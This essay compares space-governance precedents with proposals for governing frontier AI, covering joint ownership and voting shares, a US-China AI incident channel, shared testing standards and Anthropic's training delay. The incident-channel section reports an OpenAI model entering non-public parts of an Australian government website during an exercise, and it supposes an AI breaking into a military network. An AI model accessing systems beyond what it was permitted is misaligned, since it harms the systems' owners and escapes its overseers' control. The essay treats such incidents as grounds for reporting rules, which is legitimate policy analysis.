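Suppose a project has finished a powerful model. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand want to deploy it immediately, while all the other countries want three more months of tests. For the newer plan, assume the eight smaller founders hold 1.875 points each. New Zealand was not on Intelsat's founding list, so it has no vote in the first row.

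| Rules | Support for deployment | Support needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat in 1964 | 61 + 8.4 + 3.75 + 2.75 = 75.9% | 73.5% | Passes |
| MacAskill's plan, if countries buy all 23 points | 52 + 7.5 = 59.5% | 66.7% | Fails |
| MacAskill's plan, if companies buy all 23 points | 59.5 of 77 votes = 77.3% | 66.7% | Passes under the draft treaty, but fails if six founders must agree |

The last two rows differ because companies could own shares but not vote. Each share they bought would therefore give the countries' votes more weight, especially the American vote. If companies bought 22 of the 23 points, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 78 votes. That is exactly two-thirds, enough under the draft treaty to make even major decisions alone. Requiring six founders to agree would prevent this, as would a cap like Intelsat's 40 per cent.

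### Why AGI would be harder to share

Intelsat's founders could keep military satellites separate. In 1964 the Pentagon wanted to share the new system, but Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not take part if half of it was for American military use. The United States later built a separate military network. A joint AGI project could not separate the two uses this way, because the same model would serve both civilian and military users. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest limiting membership to countries that already trust one another, perhaps only the five English-speaking countries that share intelligence.

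A smaller founding group would make the problem of China worse. The Soviet Union could stay outside Intelsat without harming it much, but China has frontier developers and might race against the project. MacAskill would encourage China to join later. To make this more likely, he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, even though Taiwan makes chips the project would need. Intelsat is a partial precedent, since Taiwan's government withdrew in December 1976 and China joined the following August.

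But China would have little reason to accept these terms. It could buy at most 23 points, plus a small part of the 10 reserved for countries in good standing. The founders would hold 67, just above two-thirds, and could outvote China on everything. The Soviet Union boycotted the UN's first space committee because it, too, could be outvoted.

Leaks are another danger, because stolen weights are much easier to use than the inventions that Intelsat shared. MacAskill would encrypt the weights, divide them among the founders and require two-thirds of the founders to agree before anyone could decrypt them. This would protect a model in storage, but a government could still try to seize a running copy from a data centre on its territory. The other founders could then use the shutdown switches, if they still worked.

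Governments would also have to win over the companies that already have the models, engineers and chips. In 1964 the American government controlled the rockets and had created COMSAT to develop satellite communications. MacAskill hopes to attract AI companies with contracts for training runs much larger than they could afford alone. On current trends, he expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The United States would owe $520 billion of that and the other founders $150 billion. By comparison, Intelsat's original budget was about $2 billion in today's money.

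America's allies would have more bargaining power than the Europeans had in 1964, because frontier AI depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. They should use that power before they sign. Intelsat's interim deal worked out well for the Europeans partly because the American lead was shrinking, but a country that controlled the first AGI might pull further ahead. MacAskill's draft could leave permanent arrangements until five years after AGI arrives, when the smaller founders might have nothing left to bargain with.

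### Buying shares in AI companies instead

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving development to companies and letting people and governments around the world buy shares in them. The host government would still regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or force foreign investors out. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo", though he wants wider ownership and stronger guarantees.

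Bostrom's plan avoids some of the difficulties of a treaty. It could start immediately, would not need government money and would suit the existing companies. It would also give wealthy and powerful people in rival countries a financial reason to want the leading company to succeed. Bostrom argues that the plan would be fairer than a purely American government project, and he compares the two on the Gini scale. A score of 0 means that everyone has the same amount, and 1 means that one person has everything. He estimates that global share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92. An American project would score 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake.

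This comparison is more convincing for profits than for control. Bostrom suggests that some shares could carry 1,000 votes each and others one. If a company issued a million one-vote shares and a thousand 1,000-vote shares, the holders of the 1,000-vote shares would own about 0.1 per cent of the company but cast half the votes. Early investors would also keep very large stakes, which many people might consider an undeserved reward for starting a dangerous race.

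Foreign shareholders could not count on using the technology either. Bostrom acknowledges that the host government could still restrict exports, and he expects that rivals such as China might therefore keep their own projects. During the American export controls of June 2026, a foreign investor in Anthropic could have kept the shares but lost access to the company's best models. Countries that mainly want a share of the profits might prefer Bostrom's plan, but it would do little to protect them from unreliable suppliers. MacAskill's plan would give them a little more say, at a much higher price.

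### A space station shared with a rival

The International Space Station is another model for a joint project, and it includes a rival power. The United States invited Russia to join in 1993, partly to give Russian rocket engineers civilian work. Fifteen governments signed the present agreement in 1998. They mostly contributed equipment and services instead of buying shares. Each partner owns and legally controls its own modules, and can protect its technical secrets.

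The American and Russian sections of the International Space Station depend on each other. Russian engines provide much of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit, and American solar panels supply power to the Russian section. This dependence helped cooperation survive Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, as did the station's having little military value. China has never taken part in the station.

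The United States and China could use a similar design for a joint AI safety laboratory, with each country supplying its own computers and keeping its most capable models at home. Building AGI together this way would be much harder, because each country can train frontier models without the other and would have to choose to give up that independence.

### Verdict

Intelsat's joint ownership worked under conditions that don't hold for AI: one government controlled the rockets, the main rival had little need to compete, and military users could have their own satellites. Weighted voting worked among allies and would also work for an AI project among allies, but it would not attract China. The attempt to keep a single global satellite system failed once other members could launch their own satellites. Cooperation with a rival worked on the International Space Station because both sides needed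 each other and neither gained much military power from it. If governments build AGI together, they should cap the largest member's vote and require most founders to approve major decisions from the start, because the leading member may have no reason to share control later.

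## Acting without a new treaty

An organisation like Intelsat needs a treaty before it can start work, and COPUOS has not produced one since 1979. States and companies have handled many newer problems in space by warning one another, writing technical standards and forming groups of willing countries. Sometimes a single state or company has chosen to hold back. Most international work on AI safety now takes the same forms.

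### A duty to consult that nobody has used

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires a state to consult other countries before doing anything in space that it has reason to believe could cause "potentially harmful interference" with their peaceful activities. A state worried about another country's plans may also request consultation.

The rule grew out of Project West Ford, a US Air Force experiment that aimed to bounce radio signals off a belt of tiny copper wires in orbit. Astronomers feared it would interfere with their observations, and the Soviet Union protested at the UN. Listner's *The Paradox of Article IX and National Security Space Activities* recounts that the first batch of wires clumped together after its launch in October 1961. The United States then agreed to share the results and to consult before similar experiments. It launched a second batch in May 1963, which did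 not harm astronomy.

Protest had therefore changed American behaviour before consultation became a treaty duty in 1967. The duty seems to have had no effect. Listner found that by the end of 2022 no state had formally invoked the duty to consult or the right to request consultation. Japan questioned China about its 2007 anti-satellite test only after the test had taken place.

Under Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, each state decides for itself whether it must consult others. Mineiro (2010), in *Article IX's Principle of Due Regard and International Consultations*, identifies three conditions for this duty: a state must be planning an activity in space, it must have reason to believe the activity would cause potentially harmful interference, and the interference must affect other parties' peaceful activities. The treaty names no body to decide whether a plan meets these conditions and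 sets no procedure for the talks. Mineiro argues that a state must at least contact the countries at risk and tell them enough to protect themselves.

Listner attributes the lack of consultations to secrecy. A state that consults about a military project reveals something about it, and a state that asks about a rival's project may reveal how it found out. He suggests that decades of silence may have created an unwritten exemption for national security, though he calls this "notional". Secrecy can't explain everything, because the United States announced its 2008 satellite interception well in advance and still no state asked for consultation. No state has invoked Article IX over Starlink's effect on astronomy either, although that is a commercial matter and very similar to the original complaint about copper wires.

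A similar clause for AI would probably fail in the same way. If a government had to consult others before its companies released a "potentially harmful" model, it could nearly always decide that the model wasn't harmful enough. A better trigger would be one the government could not reinterpret, such as a set amount of training compute or a failed safety test.

### China's complaint about Starlink

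China's space station orbits about 390 kilometres up. In May and June 2021 a Starlink satellite descended from about 555 kilometres to 382, and on 1 July the station moved to avoid it. On 21 October the station moved again because another Starlink satellite was manoeuvring continuously and Chinese controllers could not predict its path.

China reported both incidents in a diplomatic note published by the United Nations, *Note verbale datée du 3 décembre 2021* (2021). The note cited Article V of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires states to report dangers to astronauts, and Article VI, which makes the United States responsible for SpaceX's activities in space. It did not cite Article IX. Listner suspects that China wanted to avoid setting a precedent for consultation. A simpler explanation is that Article IX concerns planned activities, and the incidents had already happened.

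The American reply, the United Nations' *Note verbale datée du 28 janvier 2022* (2022), stated that the US military checks all active satellites for possible collisions and sends its analysis to the operators concerned, including China's. Since November 2014 it has also sent the Chinese government emergency notices about the most serious risks. It sent none in these two cases because it did not think either had reached its emergency threshold. The United States also said it knew of no attempt by China to contact the US military or the satellites' operator before complaining to the UN.

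Both governments may have been right by their own standards. Breaking Defense (2022) reported that operators calculate collision risks with different models and act at different thresholds, and that neither government published the distances. If both sides had estimated a 1 in 50,000 chance of collision, an operator with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would have done nothing, while one with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would have moved its spacecraft.

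The UN office that received the notes has no role in settling such disputes, so the exchange only put two positions on record. SatNews (2026) reported in January that China had raised the 2021 incidents again at an informal meeting of the Security Council.

### China contacts NASA

Direct contact between NASA and China's space agency eventually improved. Alvin Drew, NASA's director of space sustainability, described the change at a conference in Sydney in October 2025, according to The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety*. For years NASA had emailed the Chinese agency about possible collisions, offering to move its own satellite if China left its satellite where it was. Often nobody replied, and once the Chinese satellite moved anyway. The day before Drew spoke, the Chinese agency contacted NASA first, which he said had never happened before. It had spotted a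 possible collision, and it asked NASA to leave its satellite in place and offered to move its own.

China may have wanted to make space safer, or to protect the large constellations it was now launching. The contact affected how two operators managed their satellites, which the diplomatic notes had not. At the same conference, a Chinese speaker, Shen, said that China preferred voluntary coordination to a treaty on space traffic because of concerns about sovereignty and limits on what armed forces share (Kratos).

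But a link between two space agencies doesn't help every operator. Two months later a Starlink satellite and a Chinese one passed within about 200 metres of each other, and SpaceX blamed a lack of coordination, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Warns of Near Starlink Collision With Chinese Satellites*. An Amazon manager told the Sydney conference that about 1,500 working satellites cross the orbits of the company's internet constellation, and that it had contact details for only half of them. When his team telephoned a South Korean operator about a possible collision, the person who answered said he hadn't ordered anything from Amazon. A manager from a Chinese satellite company also complained that he always knew whom to call about radio frequencies, but not about a satellite's movements.

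### The US-China channel for AI incidents

Each government's summary contains only one sentence on the AI channel that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026. The White House promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI means super intelligence, while the Chinese text says "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said that each government would use the channel to notify the other quickly of serious incidents involving its own models.

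EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The two countries' militaries also plan a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A report that an AI system had broken into a military network might belong in either channel.

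| | Collision warnings | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the danger first | The US military, which tracks both countries' satellites | Usually only the developer, or the victim |
| What triggers an alert | An American emergency threshold | Nothing announced |
| Who receives it | A contact point that China has named | Nobody named publicly |
| What the receiver does | Moves the satellite or keeps it still | Nothing agreed |

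The first row matters most. The United States can warn China about a collision without admitting fault, since it is often only passing on what its radar has detected. But a government using the AI channel, as Bessent describes it, would be reporting its own company's failure to a rival, and perhaps revealing what the company's model could do.

The United States would still have a good reason to warn another country when an American AI model enters its systems. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during an internal exercise. If the website had been Chinese, Chinese officials would have seen an intrusion from American computers and might have suspected American intelligence. The United States could have warned China quickly, naming the model, listing the IP addresses it had used and confirming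 that OpenAI had stopped it. China might not have believed the explanation, but it could have checked the addresses against its own records.

A simple threshold could work. Each government would report, within 24 hours of learning of it, any case in which a model under its companies' control had entered a computer system in the other country without permission. The victim may detect such an intrusion anyway, so a government would gain less by hiding it. The threshold would leave out dangerous behaviour inside a laboratory, which neither government is likely to disclose voluntarily at first.

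It is unclear whether the dialogue that accompanies the channel took place in November as planned. Bessent had expected it to cover testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The governments had not announced a separate date for it by 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The presidents discussed AI, but neither government seems to have announced a session of the dialogue, and there is no public sign that either has used the channel.

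### How debris rules reached national licences

Engineers at space agencies wrote the first international rules on space debris. Their committee, the IADC, includes the American, Russian, Chinese and European agencies, and it published the rules as guidelines in 2002. Under the guidelines, operators should release as little debris as possible, prevent break-ups and avoid collisions. They should also remove satellites and rocket stages from crowded orbits after use, and in low orbits they should do so within 25 years.

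COPUOS adopted a shorter set of space debris guidelines in 2007. The guidelines kept the general aims but left out the 25-year limit, so the committee's 67 members could agree to remove old satellites without agreeing on a deadline.

National regulators can set numerical limits in law. In 2022 the FCC cut the time a satellite may stay in low orbit after its mission ends from 25 years to five, as Advanced Television notes, and it did not need agreement from COPUOS. The European Space Agency (ESA) adopted a five-year limit for its own projects in 2023. While ignoring a guideline may cause a company some embarrassment, breaching a licence condition can lead to a fine, as it did for DISH.

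ESA measures compliance every year. The figures below come from the May edition of its latest report, ESA (2026), and their wide ranges reflect changes over time.

| Objects | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites under 1,000 kg retired from low orbits since 2020 | In orbits low enough to decay within 25 years unaided | 86–99% |
| Heavier satellites retired from low orbits since 2020 | Due to leave within 25 years | 57% |
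| Satellites in low orbits that need a disposal manoeuvre | Removed successfully, 25-year limit | 5–85%, rising |
| The same satellites | Removed successfully, five-year limit | 5–65% |
| Rocket stages in low orbits that need a disposal manoeuvre | Removed successfully, 25-year limit | 45–90%, levelling off |
| Satellites in geostationary orbit | Moved out of the way successfully | 70–90% |

The first row is little evidence of whether the guidelines work, because many companies choose very low orbits for other reasons, such as faster internet connections. Suppose 900 of 1,000 retired satellites comply simply because they are in such orbits, and operators deliberately remove 50 of the other 100. The compliance rate is 95 per cent, but the guidelines changed the outcome for at most 50 satellites.

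The third row is better evidence, because those operators had to use fuel. The treatment of used rocket stages is also better evidence. Over the past decade, the share that ground crews steered back into the atmosphere rose from 10 per cent to more than 65 per cent. The ESA attributes some of these gains to large constellations, so they can't all be due to the guidelines. China's space agency sits on the committee that set the 25-year limit, but The Space Review reports that some Chinese launches have left upper stages in orbits where they will stay for longer than that.

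Compliance is rising too slowly. Operators put more than 4,000 satellites into orbit in 2025. If they launched that many every year and removed 90 per cent of them on time, about 400 a year would stay in orbit. ESA (2026) reports that the projected long-term effect of current space activity became about ten times worse in a single year. It concludes that someone will have to start removing old debris as well.

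### Testing standards for AI models

A possible AI counterpart to the debris committee is the network of government AI safety institutes that nine countries and the European Union launched in San Francisco in November 2024. The institutes test models and study how to make them safer. They have tested the same models together, partly to learn why two laboratories can get different results. Results often differ because of details such as how many attempts a model gets or which tools it can use. The network's new name refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety.

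This work is useful for the same reason the 25-year figure was. A rule that developers must test for dangerous abilities achieves little if each developer can choose an easy test. The network could recommend a method, and regulators could then require it. The EU is well placed to go first because its AI Act already requires developers of the largest models to use standardised, up-to-date testing protocols.

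The debris committee had two advantages over the AI network. Its member agencies launched satellites themselves, so they knew the engineering and could follow their own advice, whereas the safety institutes mostly depend on companies for access to models. The committee also included Russia and China, while China did not help found the AI network. Chinese experts could still join particular tests, which would be much easier to arrange than bringing China into a treaty.

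The timetable for space rules would be far too slow for AI, however. Twenty years passed between the first guidelines and the FCC's five-year rule. AI testers will need to revise their methods every few months, so regulators should refer to the latest version of those methods instead of copying one version into law.

### Two clubs for the Moon

The United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon, in October 2020. Signatories promise to share scientific data, help astronauts in trouble and register what they launch. They also accept that mining the Moon is not by itself a claim to territory. The Accords had 56 signatories in October 2025 and 70 by August 2026, about four times the number of parties to the Moon Agreement.

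Neither Russia nor China has signed the Artemis Accords. In 2021 they announced their own project, a planned base at the Moon's south pole called the International Lunar Research Station, and about a dozen other countries have joined. AI similarly has an American-led group, Pax Silica, and a Chinese-led one, WAICO.

Critics say such clubs split the law because each group develops its own reading of the same treaty. For example, the Accords treat avoiding harmful interference as a principle of the Outer Space Treaty, but one objection, set out on the blog Ground Based Space Matters, is that Article IX of the treaty expressly requires only consultation. The Accords also introduce "safety zones", areas around a base or a mine where signatories will notify one another and coordinate their work. A country outside the club might see a safety zone as, in effect, a territorial claim.

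So far the split is smaller than critics feared. Saudi Arabia left the Moon Agreement after joining the Accords, but Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands belong to both. Thailand and Senegal have joined both the Accords and the Chinese-Russian project. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Weeden (2023) supported the Accords but warned that trying to shut China out of wider talks on space governance would probably make it more hostile to the existing law. A club of states can coexist with a shared forum as long as its members keep taking part in the forum.

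The Artemis Accords will be tested most seriously if the American-led and Chinese-led groups build near the same ice on the Moon. Suppose an American company declares a two-kilometre safety zone around a mine, and a Chinese rover needs to cross it. China never agreed to the zone, so the two governments would have to rely on Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, which no country has used, and American law restricts NASA's dealings with China. For now, the Accords mostly show which countries want to work with the United States, since most signatories have no plans to go to the Moon and give up nothing by signing.

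AI clubs would have to apply their rules much sooner than space clubs, because their leading members already have frontier developers. If one club defined a dangerous model by its training compute and another by its abilities, a developer could comply with one set of rules and break the other. The two clubs could avoid this by using the same tests, even if they disagreed about what to do with the results.

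### Anthropic's six-week delay

A state or company can also act alone, as the United States did with its moratorium on destructive anti-satellite tests. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments but has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

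In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the 42 days that Anthropic gave up. Most of the gap arises because Anthropic's rivals can keep training while it waits, and its own researchers can use the time to prepare a better run.

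The delay could be worth much more than a two-day postponement if Anthropic used the six weeks to stop someone from stealing its next model's weights. But the estimate is a fair reason to doubt that one careful company can slow the whole field.

Anthropic gave up more by delaying than the United States did with its test moratorium, which mostly formalized what the country was already doing. Anthropic changed its schedule while competing with other developers. But everyone would know if the United States broke its promise, whereas outsiders have to take Anthropic's word.

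Anthropic's delay would matter far more if OpenAI, Google and the leading Chinese developers also delayed, and each would want to know that the others had really stopped. Anthropic could make its next delay more useful by letting an outside auditor confirm it and by offering to wait longer if its rivals do too.

### Verdict

The duty to consult in Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty failed because each state could decide that it didn't apply. American collision warnings worked, but the United States could see the danger itself, which a sender of AI warnings can't do. An AI incident channel therefore needs a written threshold for reporting, a named contact and a deadline. Debris standards worked best once regulators put them into licences, but they failed to keep up with the growth in launches. AI testing standards could follow the same route, though much faster. The Artemis Accords have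 not been tested, because no two groups have yet wanted the same part of the Moon. Unilateral restraint can change what one developer does, but it will not slow frontier AI much unless rivals join in and can check on one another.
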